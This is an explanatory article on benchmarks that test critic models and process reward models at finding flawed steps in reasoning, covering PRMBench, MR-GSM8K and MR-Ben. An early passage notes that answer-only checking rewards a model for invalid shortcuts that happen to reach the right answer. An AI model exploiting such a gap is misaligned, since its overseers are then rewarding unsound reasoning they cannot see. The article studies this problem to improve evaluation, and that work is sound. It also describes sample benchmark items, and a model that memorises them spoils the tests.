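# Error categories in PRMBench, MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben, and what they reveal about models that check reasoning

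## What does a critic do when it grades reasoning step by step?

PRMBench, MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben are benchmarks for models that check reasoning. Each is a fixed set of problems with worked solutions, many of them flawed, and the model being tested has to find the flaws. The solutions come from language models, which usually work through a hard problem in a series of short steps that ends in an answer. A *critic* is any model that judges such solutions, a task researchers call *meta-reasoning*. Developers use critics mainly to pick the best of several solutions and to supply the reward when they train another model by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A critic's mistake can therefore lead to a wrong solution being picked or rewarded.

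Checking the final answer would be far simpler than checking every step, and a small example shows why it falls short. Of the 64 pupils in a school year, 16 walk to school and the rest take the bus. What fraction take the bus? A model might write:

1. The fraction who walk is 16/64.
2. The digit 6 appears both above and below the line, so strike it out: 16/64 = 1/4.
3. The rest take the bus, so the fraction is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

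The answer is right, but step 2 is invalid and reaches the correct value by chance. The same trick turns 26/64 into 2/4, when the true value is 13/32. A program that compares only the last line with an answer key will pass this solution, and a model rewarded for it is also rewarded for using the trick.

Such cases are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics read model-written solutions line by line. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a faulty step in 3.5% for GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% for MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% for OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level problems). Twelve open Qwen and Llama models of that period wrote the solutions, and the rate rose with difficulty for all twelve. Stronger models may well make such errors less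 often on the same problems.

### Scoring the answer or scoring each step

A *reward model* is a critic that outputs a number. An *outcome reward model* gives one number for the whole solution and learns only from whether final answers were right. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early one, which ranked many sampled solutions at test time so that the system could output the top one. The training data are easy to produce. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a method in which a generator writes multiple solutions to each question, and each solution is labelled 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the bus solution above would get a 1.

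A *process reward model* (PRM) gives each step a score meant to reflect how likely that step is to be correct. Training one requires labels for individual steps, which are harder to get than labels for final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used labels written by paid annotators, while some later PRMs use labels estimated automatically.

Step labels show where a solution goes wrong. Most model-written solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labelling a whole solution "wrong" gives little information, and an outcome reward model has to infer where the error is. Lightman and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams and kept the one with the highest score. This gave the right answer 72.9% of the time with their PRM and 63.8% with their outcome reward model. The two models were trained on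 different data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the label type, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions.

Whether grading each step is worth the extra work depends on what the user needs. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that process and outcome feedback led to similar final-answer accuracy on grade-school problems. It recommends outcome feedback when only the final answer matters and is easy to check, and process feedback, or something that approximates it, when the reasoning itself has to be sound.

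### How a score becomes a verdict

A PRM is usually a language model that scores each step of a solution. In the design of Lightman and colleagues, the model processes the solution once and, at the end of each step, predicts a single token that stands for a label. The step's score is the probability of the "positive" label. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly scores a step by the probability of the positive answer word. Its prompt contains the problem, the steps so far and the current step, and instructs the model to determine whether the current step is logically correct.

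Benchmarks require a yes-or-no verdict on each step, so someone has to choose a *threshold*. Steps that score above it count as correct, and steps below it count as errors. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of the bus solution scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90. The whole solution passes with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.8 the same PRM correctly flags step 2.

There is no agreed threshold for counting a step as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 and locates the error at the first step that scores below it. Lightman and colleagues were stricter when they used their large PRM to label training data for smaller ones. They counted a step as wrong if the model put more than 20% on the negative label, because they had noticed that it slightly favoured positive labels. For two PRMs that output plain scores, Zheng and colleagues picked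 the threshold that gave the best result on their GSM8K problems and used it on the harder sets too. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, use a separate threshold for each model. A PRM's benchmark result therefore depends partly on a threshold set outside the model, and a PRM that looks lenient may only have a badly chosen one.

Moving the cut-off helps only if sound and wrong steps get different scores. Song and colleagues give an example where the scores differ little. The problem is to evaluate a product of four cosine terms. After seven sound steps, the solution turns to an irrelevant formula for sums of sines but still reaches the correct value, 1/8. The open model Math-Shepherd-7B scored the seven sound steps between 76.7 and 87.5 out of 100, and the six wrong steps that followed, steps 8 to 13, between 72.1 and 78.5. Any cut-off low enough to accept all seven sound steps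 also accepts at least one wrong step.

Choosing between whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which for the bus solution gives 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 0.60. The common alternative is to take the lowest score, here 0.70. Multiplying slightly disadvantages long solutions, since each additional step can only lower the product.

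A general language model can also serve as a critic without special training if it is given a suitable prompt. Zheng and colleagues give the model the problem and the solution in numbered paragraphs, and ask for the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. The model may write out its checks before it gives a number, which a PRM of the kind described above does not do. Song and colleagues ask for two scores per step, one for validity and one for redundancy. Each score is between −1 and +1, and a redundancy score of +1 means that the step could be removed without loss. They then use a threshold to turn these scores into verdicts, as they do for PRMs.

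### Positive, neutral and negative steps

Many PRMs were trained on *PRM800K*, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers marked a step *positive* if it was correct and reasonable, *negative* if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and *neutral* if it fell in between. The paper's two descriptions of neutral steps do not quite match. The main text gives as examples a step that is subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. But in the labelling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution.

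Under the instructions, a line such as "Let us note again that there are 64 pupils in total" would be neutral if added to the bus solution, because it is true but does not help solve the problem.

The third label let Lightman and colleagues put off deciding whether such steps are acceptable. They later counted neutral steps as positive, though the choice made little difference for picking solutions. When step scores were multiplied together, their PRM reached the right answer on 78.2% of test problems if neutral counted as positive and 77.4% if it counted as negative. Zheng and colleagues also counted neutral steps as positive when they trained their own PRM on the dataset. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs beyond mathematics, keeps the distinction by separating GOOD steps from OK ones, which may be correct but unnecessary or redundant.

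The choice matters much more for finding errors. Song and colleagues observe that neutral steps in PRM training data are often redundant, and PRMBench counts redundancy as an error. A PRM trained with neutral steps as positive has therefore learned to accept many steps of the kind it should flag on PRMBench.

For most of PRM800K, labelling stopped at the first negative step, which kept the cost down. The step labels therefore added nothing to outcome labels on correct solutions, and only the location of the first mistake on incorrect ones. PRMs trained on this data also had few labelled examples of the steps that follow an error.

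### Three demands on a critic

A critic's most basic task is to judge whether the whole solution is sound. This is harder than comparing final answers, because the critic should reject the bus solution even though its answer is correct. A critic can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If it rejected the bus solution because of the subtraction in step 3, it would be right that the solution is flawed but wrong about where the error is and what it is.

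A second demand is to find the *first error step*, the earliest step at which the solution goes wrong. This is the task of ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions. For a solution with steps numbered from 0 to n − 1, the critic must return the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if all are correct. Zheng and colleagues compute the accuracy a on flawed solutions and the accuracy b on correct ones, and combine them as

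F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A critic that approves everything has b = 100% and a = 0, so its score is zero. A critic that finds fault everywhere also scores zero.

Restricting the task to the earliest error avoids an ambiguity. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the next five lines may apply valid algebra to the wrong number, and it is unclear whether those lines count as correct. The first error is easier to define but still hard to agree on. Zheng and colleagues assigned three experts to each solution, added up to two more where they disagreed, and discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened for about 30% of solutions. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8%.

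Some of a critic's apparent mistakes may come from differences in how benchmarks and training labels define an error. Under ProcessBench's guidelines, leaving out a justification is an error only if the gap undermines the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), which derives step labels from the proof-checking language Lean, marks the first unjustified step, even if it is true. A critic trained on such labels should flag a true but unsupported step, and ProcessBench will then record the flag as too early. Over three successive checkpoints of one LeanPRM training run, the number of flags placed before the reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. That fits this explanation, but the training data also changed between the first two checkpoints, and nobody had yet audited the early flags.

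Finally, a critic must handle different kinds of errors. It might catch every multiplication mistake but overlook a missing assumption or a circular argument, and a single overall score would hide this. ProcessBench cannot reveal such a weakness. Its guidelines mention mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors, but Zheng and colleagues did not have the experts record which kind they found, because they judged such classification intractable.

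MR-GSM8K, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), has 2,999 solutions to grade-school math problems. The critic must judge whether each solution is correct and, if not, identify the first wrong step and explain the error in its own words. MR-Ben, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), sets the same task for 5,975 solutions in mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine, logic and coding. PRMBench has 6,216 solutions with every step labeled, and the solutions are sorted into nine categories, eight of which are kinds of flaw. The other two benchmarks have no fixed list of error categories, so the kind of error appears only in the free-text explanation.

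## How do MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben record what went wrong?

For every flawed solution in MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben, human annotators wrote a short explanation of the first error. The critic's explanation is also free text, so a person or another model has to check whether the two describe the same error. The test is demanding, but free-text explanations make it hard to tell from the results which kinds of error critics miss.

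### The solutions in MR-GSM8K

MR-GSM8K contains 2,999 question-solution pairs, 1,428 with sound solutions and 1,571 with flawed ones. In 1,418 pairs, the question is an original GSM8K word problem. In another 222, the question also asks for a program, so the steps are lines of code. The remaining 1,359 use reversed questions, which hide one of the numbers, give the answer, and ask for the hidden number. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a buyer pays for five $700 phones with $4,000. The original question asks for the change, $500, while the reversed question gives the change and asks how much the buyer handed over. Solutions to reversed questions average 11.3 steps, compared with 7 for the original ones.

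MetaMath-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, wrote all of the solutions in MR-GSM8K. Zeng and colleagues sampled from it with some randomness and aimed for about half of the final answers to be right. They acknowledge that the benchmark covers only this model's errors. A critic could do well on MR-GSM8K and still miss errors more typical of larger models.

Two annotators labelled each pair. If they disagreed about the verdict or the first error step, a supervisor reviewed the case. Half of the pairs then went through a second check, and the authors inspected about 10%. The paper doesn't report how often the two annotators disagreed, so we can't compare their agreement with the rates Zheng and colleagues published for ProcessBench. Disagreement was probably rarer than in ProcessBench, since the problems are much easier.

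Annotators recorded the verdict, the first step with an error and the reason for the error, in that order. A solution with a wrong final answer automatically counted as wrong. If the answer was right, the annotator read the whole solution to check whether the reasoning supported it.

The prompt tells the critic to act as a grade-school mathematics teacher and go through the solution step by step before filling in these fields. The critic can earn credit for the error step only if the solution is actually flawed, and the grader checks its reason only if the verdict and the step are both right.

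### What counted as an error

The annotation manual for MR-GSM8K lists calculation errors (its example is 11 × 11 = 133), formula errors such as multiplying a speed by days instead of hours, misunderstandings of the problem, and missing plus or minus signs. The list is explicitly incomplete, and the annotators did not record which type of error they found.

The manual also describes negative steps more generally as steps that leave the path to the correct solution. After a positive or neutral step, the correct answer is still attainable. Read literally, this means the cancelled digits in the bus solution would not count as a negative step, since 16/64 does equal 1/4 and the correct answer can still be reached. But elsewhere the manual instructs annotators to accept a solution only if it reaches the correct result through correct steps, so most annotators would presumably reject the bus solution.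 The two criteria rarely conflict on grade-school problems, but when they do, the label depends on which one the annotator used.

Under MR-GSM8K's rules, annotators should not mark a step as an error if it is merely unnecessary or repetitive and does no harm. PRMBench counts such steps as errors. A critic that flags a pointless restatement of the number of pupils is therefore right on PRMBench, but on MR-GSM8K it has either rejected a sound solution or placed the first error too early.

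The manual asks annotators to write a reason that describes the faulty step, the misunderstanding behind it and the correct reasoning. They should include every way someone might explain the error, because a later reader has to compare their text with the critic's. In one of the manual's examples, Samantha is 31 and Raymond is 6 years older, but the solution subtracts and makes Raymond 25. The manual's sample reason is that Raymond should be 37 and that the age difference was misunderstood. This error could be called a misreading of the problem, a wrong operation or a sign error. Annotators writing free text don't have to choose one, and a critic can get credit for describing the mistake in any of these ways. Because the reasons are free text, anyone who wants to count the benchmark's errors by type has to sort the explanations first.

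### Three failures

Zeng and colleagues print three cases in which a critic went wrong, each in a different way.

In one problem, a basketball coach buys 8 balls at $14 each, a baseball coach buys x balls at $3 each, and the difference in cost is $85. The solution sets up 112 − 3x = 85, rearranges it to 112 − 85 = 3x, and correctly gets x = 9. GPT-4-Turbo rejected the solution, saying the first equation was wrong and should be 3x = 112 − 85, which is the same equation rearranged. Zeng and colleagues call this an example of the "reversal curse", in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. The term doesn't seem to fit well, because the reversal curse concerns facts learned in training, while here the model had both equations in front of it. The mistake looks more like a failure to recognise equivalent algebra.

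In the second case, GPT-4-Turbo missed an arithmetic error and accepted the solution. Trinity buys magazines for $72 and sells them at 11/8 of that price. The solution computes 11/8 × 72 as 90 instead of 99, so it reports a profit of $18 instead of $27. Checking it required only one multiplication and one subtraction.

In the third case, Claude 3 Sonnet found the error but explained it wrongly. Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. The solution, written as code, correctly computes 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags, but then adds the no-show rate of 1/4 to get 12.25 bags. Claude 3 Sonnet rejected the solution and pointed to this line, but said the code should have subtracted the 1/4 from the number of guests before multiplying by 0.75. That would be another unit error, since 1/4 is a proportion and not a number of guests, and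 it would also count the no-shows twice. A benchmark that only checks whether the model finds the first wrong step, as ProcessBench does, would have given Claude 3 Sonnet full marks.

### Grading the reasons

Comparing free-text reasons by hand takes a lot of work, so Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the grader. They gave it the annotators' explanation and had it judge whether the critic's explanation agreed. This is easier than finding the error, so a model could be a decent grader even if it is a mediocre critic.

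To check this, human experts graded 1,668 explanations in which a critic had found the right step. They judged 1,042 of them right and 626 wrong. GPT-4-Turbo accepted 960 of the right explanations and rejected 408 of the wrong ones, so it agreed with the experts in 82% of cases, but a grader that accepted every explanation would have agreed in 62%. GPT-4-Turbo accepted 35% of the wrong explanations but rejected only 8% of the right ones.

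Zeng and colleagues argue that the effect on the final results is small. GPT-4 scored 49.5 out of 100 overall with human grading and 51.2 with automatic grading, and Claude 2 scored 19.1 and 20.3. But these scores include two parts that need no grader. Automatic grading raised the number of reasons marked correct by 8% for GPT-4 (from 677 to 732), by 21% for Claude 2 (from 185 to 224), and by 40% for a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for the task (from 99 to 139). GPT-3.5 stayed at 73. The order of these models did not change, so automatic grades seem fine for ranking critics that are far apart. They are less suitable for measuring how often a weak critic understands the error it has found. In an earlier version of the paper, Zeng and colleagues encouraged large technology companies to pay for human grading and publish the results.

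### The MR-Score

The MR-Score combines the three tasks into one number. The verdicts enter through the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), a measure of how well two sets of yes-or-no labels agree:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of sound solutions the critic accepts, TN the number of flawed solutions it rejects, FP the number of flawed solutions it accepts, and FN the number of sound solutions it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing. A critic that gives every solution the same verdict also gets 0, although its accuracy would be around 50%. Negative values count as 0.

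The other two parts are simple shares of the flawed solutions. ACC_step is the share for which the critic names the right first error step, and ACC_reason is the share for which it gets both the step and the reason right. The total is

MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × ACC_step + 0.5 × ACC_reason.

The paper leaves the weights as symbols, but the published results determine them. Zeng and colleagues searched in steps of 0.1, and among such weights that add up to 1, only 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 turn the three parts for OpenAI's o1-preview into its published total of 70.7. The same weights reproduce the other totals in the table below to within rounding. For GPT-4-Turbo, the sum is

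0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3 = 12.66 + 14.64 + 23.15 = 50.45,

against a published score of 50.5.

| Critic | MCC (× 100) | Right step (%) | Right step and reason (%) | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86.6 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| o1-mini | 89.0 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.3 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.3 | 38.9 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 30.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 23.5 |
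| Phi-3-3.8B | 20.4 | 32.9 | 18.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 42.0 | 19.1 | 13.5 | 20.9 |

These results are from 2024, and the prompts contained no worked examples. Adding three examples did not consistently raise or lower the scores. The two o1 models, which reason at length before answering, led by about 20 points. Locating an error was much harder than rejecting a flawed solution. GPT-4-Turbo rejected 92% of the flawed solutions but identified the faulty step in only 49%. Several models specialised in mathematics scored close to zero. MetaMath-70B, a larger model from the same family as the one that wrote the solutions, scored 0.0, but it mostly failed to follow the grading instructions, so its score doesn't show that it can't recognise errors.

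The last two percentage columns also show how often the grader accepted a model's explanation once the model had found the right step. The rate was about 95% for o1-preview and GPT-4-Turbo, 84% for Llama3-70B, and 55% for Phi-3-3.8B, a small model from Microsoft. So in almost half the cases where Phi-3 found the right step, it had misunderstood the error or just guessed the step. The true rates of correct explanation are probably somewhat lower because the automatic grader is lenient.

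The choice of weights deserves some suspicion. In the earlier version, Zeng and colleagues explained the weights by the difficulty of the tasks and by the difference between human and automatic grading, but in the final version they say they picked the weights that separated the models most. The models' scores are identical in both versions, so only the explanation changed. If the weights were chosen to spread models out, the size of the gaps between models partly reflects that choice. An MR-Score of 50 also doesn't mean that a model was right half the time.

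A more practical problem is that 80% of the score comes from flawed solutions only. Rejecting a sound solution, as GPT-4-Turbo did in the basketball example, lowers the MCC but doesn't affect the other two parts. This helps Phi-3-3.8B, which rejected nearly everything, including about nine in ten sound solutions. That left its MCC at 20.4, against 42.0 for Qwen1.5-72B, but its MR-Score is still higher. The MCC gives no credit for blanket verdicts, as intended, but its weight is too small to stop a model that rejects too many sound solutions from scoring higher than one with more accurate verdicts.

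### MR-Ben: the same scheme in seven subjects

MR-Ben extends the scheme to harder questions and to subjects other than mathematics. Its mathematics, science and medicine questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers school, university and professional subjects. Its logic questions come from LogiQA, which is also multiple-choice, and its coding tasks come from MHPP, a set of problems solved by writing short Python functions. The versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium available in February 2024 wrote the solutions, so MR-Ben does not depend on a single model's mistakes.

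| Subject | Pairs | Sound solutions (%) | MR-Score, GPT-4-Turbo | MR-Score, o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 918 | 16.2 | 44.3 | 69.8 |
| Physics | 667 | 47.8 | 42.8 | 62.2 |
| Chemistry | 848 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 60.6 |
| Biology | 1,035 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | 828 | 31.0 | 38.8 | 54.3 |
| Logic | 1,441 | 51.1 | 34.1 | 46.1 |
| Coding | 238 | 31.1 | 53.6 | 65.1 |

Zeng and colleagues report that 40.3% of the solutions in MR-Ben are sound. This is the unweighted average of the seven subjects. Weighted by the number of pairs in each subject, the share is about 42%, which leaves roughly 3,440 flawed solutions.

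MR-Ben's annotators came from an annotation company and all had at least a bachelor's degree. As in MR-GSM8K, two of them labelled each solution and a quality controller settled disagreements. The annotators recorded the same three fields, plus a corrected version of the faulty step. Critics don't need to match the correction, but the grader can use it when judging their reasons.

The definition of an error is again slightly inconsistent. The paper's main text describes the first error step as one that makes the correct result unreachable. The annotators' guidelines are stricter and count any step with an obvious error as incorrect, whether or not it affects the result. The annotators seem to have followed the guidelines. One question asks for the smallest of four numbers that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, 1 when divided by 3, and 2 when divided by 5. Claude 2's solution states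 that 43 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but the remainder is 3. The mistake doesn't affect the final answer, because 43 also fails the test for division by 5 and the solution goes on to the right answer, 37. The annotators still marked that step as the first error, and GPT-4-Turbo missed it.

Cases like this are probably common in MR-Ben because, for all subjects except coding, the models that wrote the solutions were prompted to analyse each answer option in turn. A solution can then contain an error about an option that the model would have ruled out anyway.

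The closest thing to a list of error types in the guidelines is a set of suggestions for what an explanation of an error might mention: wrong facts, misunderstood facts, miscalculations, faulty logical links, and unsuitable conditions or assumptions. These are only prompts for writing the explanation, and the data has no field for them.

Some of the labels look doubtful. One medical question describes a patient who deteriorates after an operation on the colon and asks which structure the surgeon has damaged. The original answer was the spleen, but the annotators changed it to the middle colic artery, which was also Mistral-Medium's answer. They then marked Mistral-Medium's solution as flawed at step 2, mainly because it omits the fact that intravenous fluid dilutes the blood, although the step sensibly concludes that there may be hidden bleeding. If the original answer was right, the more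 serious error is in step 5, which rules out the spleen. GPT-4-Turbo approved all the steps and so got no credit, but it's hard to say what a good critic should have answered.

### Grading and results in MR-Ben

GPT-4-Turbo also graded the reasons in MR-Ben. The authors checked a sample of 100 of its grades and agreed with 92, with the lowest rate in mathematics (10 of 13). The 92% agreement is higher than the 82% in MR-GSM8K, but it may not mean that the grading was better. In a larger sample of 1,436 explanations, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 86%. If most explanations in the smaller sample were also right, a grader could reach high agreement by accepting nearly everything. The appendix also describes the check as examining whether GPT-4-Turbo had graded correctly, which is an easier test to pass than a comparison with grades people had assigned beforehand.

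The same appendix compares how GPT-4-Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-72B graded the same explanations. They accepted similar numbers in most subjects, but in coding GPT-4-Turbo accepted 83 of 138 and DeepSeek-Coder accepted 100. GPT-4-Turbo accepted the fewest in every subject, so grading with either of the others would probably have produced slightly higher scores.

One example in the paper shows how loosely two explanations of an error can match. The question compares two ways of repaying a $10,000 loan. GPT-3.5 announces calculations in six steps without doing any of them, then chooses the wrong option. The annotators identify the error as picking the wrong option in the last step, while GPT-4-Turbo, as critic, identifies it as picking an option there without showing any work. GPT-4-Turbo, as grader, accepted this as the same reason. Both explanations are reasonable, but one is about a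 wrong result and the other about missing support, and a scheme with categories would have to separate them. The annotators' correction is also wrong, because it gives option D, a difference of $383, while the loan terms lead to $382, which is option C.

MR-Ben uses the same MR-Score, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These weights reproduce Llama3-70B's published scores in all seven subjects, but they don't fit every published figure. GPT-4-Turbo's three component scores for logic combine to 31.0, while the table lists 34.1. Differences of two or three points between models on this benchmark therefore mean little.

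As of December 2024, o1-preview had the highest average over MR-Ben's seven subjects, with 58.9, followed by o1-mini (51.0), GPT-4o (45.8) and GPT-4-Turbo (43.2). Qwen2-72B was the best open model, with 33.3. The models' scores differed far more on checking solutions than on answering questions. On MMLU, the source of most of the questions, GPT-4-Turbo got 86.4% right and Mistral-Large 81.2%. On MR-Ben, GPT-4-Turbo's score was about twice Mistral-Large's 21.3.

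Zeng and colleagues also gave models 100 flawed solutions from each subject and told them in advance that each solution was wrong. The share of first error steps that Llama3-70B found rose from 14.5% to 34.6%, so much of its difficulty apparently came from treating flawed solutions as correct. GPT-4-Turbo barely improved, from 40.9% to 41.6%, and still failed to find most of the errors it had missed without the hint.

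### What results by subject can show

Results by subject are useful to anyone who needs a critic for a particular field. For example, o1-preview was a much more reliable critic in mathematics than in logic. Skill in a field also doesn't guarantee skill in checking work there. DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model trained specially for programming, scored 5.0 on coding and 10.2 on average. In mathematics, o1-preview led GPT-4-Turbo by 25.5 points, but in biology it led by only 9.4, perhaps because longer reasoning helps more with rechecking calculations than with recalling facts.

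Grouping results by subject doesn't show what kind of error a solution contains. MR-Ben also reports results for four types of reasoning (knowledge, arithmetic, algorithmic and logic), of which logic was the hardest. These types seem to describe the questions rather than the errors, since a solution to a logic question can go wrong because of a misread sentence, and a solution to a mathematics question because of an invalid inference. One solution by Claude 2, classed under physics, contains a knowledge error, an arithmetic error and a guess. The question asks how much work it takes to accelerate a proton to 60% of the speed of light. Claude 2 uses the classical formula for kinetic energy, which doesn't hold at that speed, drops the factor of one half while calculating, and picks the option closest to its result, which happens to be right.

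MR-Ben records only the first of these errors. This skews estimates of how common each kind is, since errors in choosing a formula tend to come early and errors in calculation tend to come later. It also hides some of the errors that critics miss. In a chemistry solution about the magnetic moment of a carbon-13 nucleus, the annotators marked the formula in step 1 as wrong. Step 6 then multiplies the numbers incorrectly, giving 3.14 × 10⁻²⁷ instead of 3.55 × 10⁻²⁷. GPT-4-Turbo approved both steps, but the benchmark counts only one miss and attributes it to the formula.

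Differences between subjects can also come from the mix of solutions. A critic that accepts 80% of sound solutions and rejects 80% of flawed ones in every subject would have an MCC of 0.59 in biology, where 60% of solutions are sound, but 0.48 in mathematics, where only 16% are. The lower MCC would reduce its MR-Score by about two points, even though the critic is equally good at both subjects. A separate weakness is that the coding results are based on only about 164 flawed programs, so each one moves the share of correct steps by 0.6 points.

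Researchers could still sort the written explanations by kind of error and compute how often critics miss each kind, and the explanations are detailed enough to make this worth trying. But they would need a fixed set of categories and rules for borderline cases, and the annotators did not always agree on what the error was. For the carbon-13 solution, the benchmark stores two explanations with different corrected formulas, only one of which leads to the answer in the key.

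## Which categories does PRMBench test, and how were its flawed solutions made?

To find out which kinds of error critics miss, researchers need to know what kind each error is. Zheng and colleagues judged it intractable to classify the errors in ordinary model-written solutions. For PRMBench, Song and colleagues chose a kind of error first and had GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, write it into a correct solution, so the intended category is known from the start. The drawback is that GPT-4o made these errors on request, whereas the errors in MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben arose in models' attempts to solve problems.

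PRMBench has nine categories in three groups. Each category is named after a quality of a good solution or an ability of a good critic, so circular reasoning comes under "non-circular logic".

| Group | Name in PRMBench | Flaw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Redundant step | Solving the same equation twice |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Circular reasoning | Assuming the answer in order to verify it |
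| Soundness | Empirical soundness | Counterfactual step | Adding a fee the problem never mentions |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Contradiction between steps | Using x² = x + 1, then x² = x − 1 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | Rule that doesn't apply here | Replacing a cube with a cube root |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | Confidently stated error | "Correcting" a right answer to a wrong one |
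| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | Missing condition | Ignoring where a square root is defined |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | Disguised falsehood | Stretching a theorem beyond its scope |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | None | Two correct solutions to one problem |

The definitions below come from the instructions that Song and colleagues wrote for generating the data.

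### Simplicity: redundancy and circular logic

A step is redundant if removing it would leave the solution correct. In the paper's notation, A → B is a correct inference and the flawed version is A → C → B, where C is the redundant step. Every line of such a solution can be true, and the final answer can be right.

One problem appears in several categories: if x² − x − 1 = 0, what is x³ − 2x + 1? The equation gives x² = x + 1. Using this twice gives

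x³ − 2x + 1 = x(x + 1) − 2x + 1 = x² + x − 2x + 1 = (x + 1) + x − 2x + 1 = 2.

In the redundant version, an extra step just before the last substitution solves x² − x − 1 = 0 again to verify that x² = x + 1. An earlier step already used this fact, so the extra step is labelled negative.

However, the original solution already contained unnecessary steps. It begins by applying the quadratic formula to find x = (1 ± √5)/2, then never uses the result. Those steps also meet the definition of redundancy, but only the inserted step has a negative label, so a critic that flags the unused formula loses credit.

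Circular logic is a chain that starts at a step S and returns to it (S → A → B → S). The instructions describe it as a special form of redundancy. *R-PRM* (2025), which proposes a PRM that reasons about each step, describes the category slightly differently, as conclusions that come back as premises. The difference matters because using a conclusion as its own premise is a fallacy. A solution can also return to an earlier line without relying on it, which adds unnecessary text but proves nothing false.

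The circular version of the x² problem is closer to the second description. Step 8 assumes "for verification" that x³ − 2x + 1 = 2. The solution then substitutes x² = x + 1 and concludes at step 11 that simplifying confirms the assumption. According to the explanation stored with the item, steps 8 and 9 are flawed because they assume the result, and step 11 is flawed because it verifies the result by substituting it back.

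This example is less clearly circular than the explanation suggests. The left-hand side simplifies to 2 whether or not anyone assumes it does, so the algebra would be a valid check if the solution wrote it out. The solution omits the simplification and gives no reason for trying 2.

The same example shows how much GPT-4o could change a solution. It kept the first seven of the original 21 steps and replaced the other 14 with five new ones, so a critic sees a largely rewritten solution rather than the original with one bad line.

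### Soundness: four ways for a step to be false

A *counterfactual* step contradicts the ground truth or an established theory. The word usually refers to what would have happened in other circumstances, but here it means contrary to fact. According to the instructions, such errors can come from an outdated theory, a theory with an important constraint left out, or a false assumption.

The example is a currency problem. In 1992 a scoop of gelato cost 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States. At that rate, how many dollars are 1,000,000 lire worth? The correct solution computes 1.50/1,200 = 0.00125 dollars per lira and gets $1,250. The flawed version reaches $1,250 and then adds 10% for transaction fees, which gives $1,375. The problem doesn't mention any fees. (A real fee would also reduce the number of dollars received, but the stored explanation objects only to the invented assumption.)

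A *step contradiction* is a conflict between two steps of the same solution. PRMBench's notation for this is Sᵢ ⊥ Sⱼ. In the contradictory version of the x² problem, step 5 correctly replaces x² with x + 1, but step 8 replaces it with x − 1, so the final answer is 0 instead of 2. A critic could catch this by comparing the two steps, without knowing any mathematics beyond what the solution contains.

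A critic could also catch the error in this example more easily, because step 8 begins with the words "Incorrectly substitute". An item like this therefore reveals little about a critic's ability to compare steps. The wording also doesn't follow GPT-4o's instructions, which were to write reasoning that looks plausible.

*Domain inconsistency* means using a statement that holds in other settings but not in this one. A clear example would be applying Pythagoras' theorem to a triangle without a right angle. In the paper's own, less clear example, step 7 of the x² solution cites a "property of cubic roots" to replace x³ with ∛x, and the solution ends with the expression ∛x − x + 1 instead of a number.

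According to the stored explanation, this substitution is valid for "root-based equations", but it isn't a general rule for them. Among the real numbers, x³ = ∛x holds only for −1, 0 and 1. The last step also changes −2x to −x for no reason, a second mistake that isn't listed separately in the explanation. A critic that noticed only this second mistake could reject the last step and get credit under domain inconsistency without recognising the false rule.

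The last soundness category, confidence invariance, covers errors stated with unwarranted certainty, which the instructions call *confident hallucinations*. The name suggests that a critic's judgement shouldn't depend on how sure a solution sounds. In the example, the lire solution reaches $1,250, but a recheck wrongly concludes that 0.00125 × 1,000,000 should be 12,500 and that the earlier calculation must have been wrong, so the final answer is $12,500.

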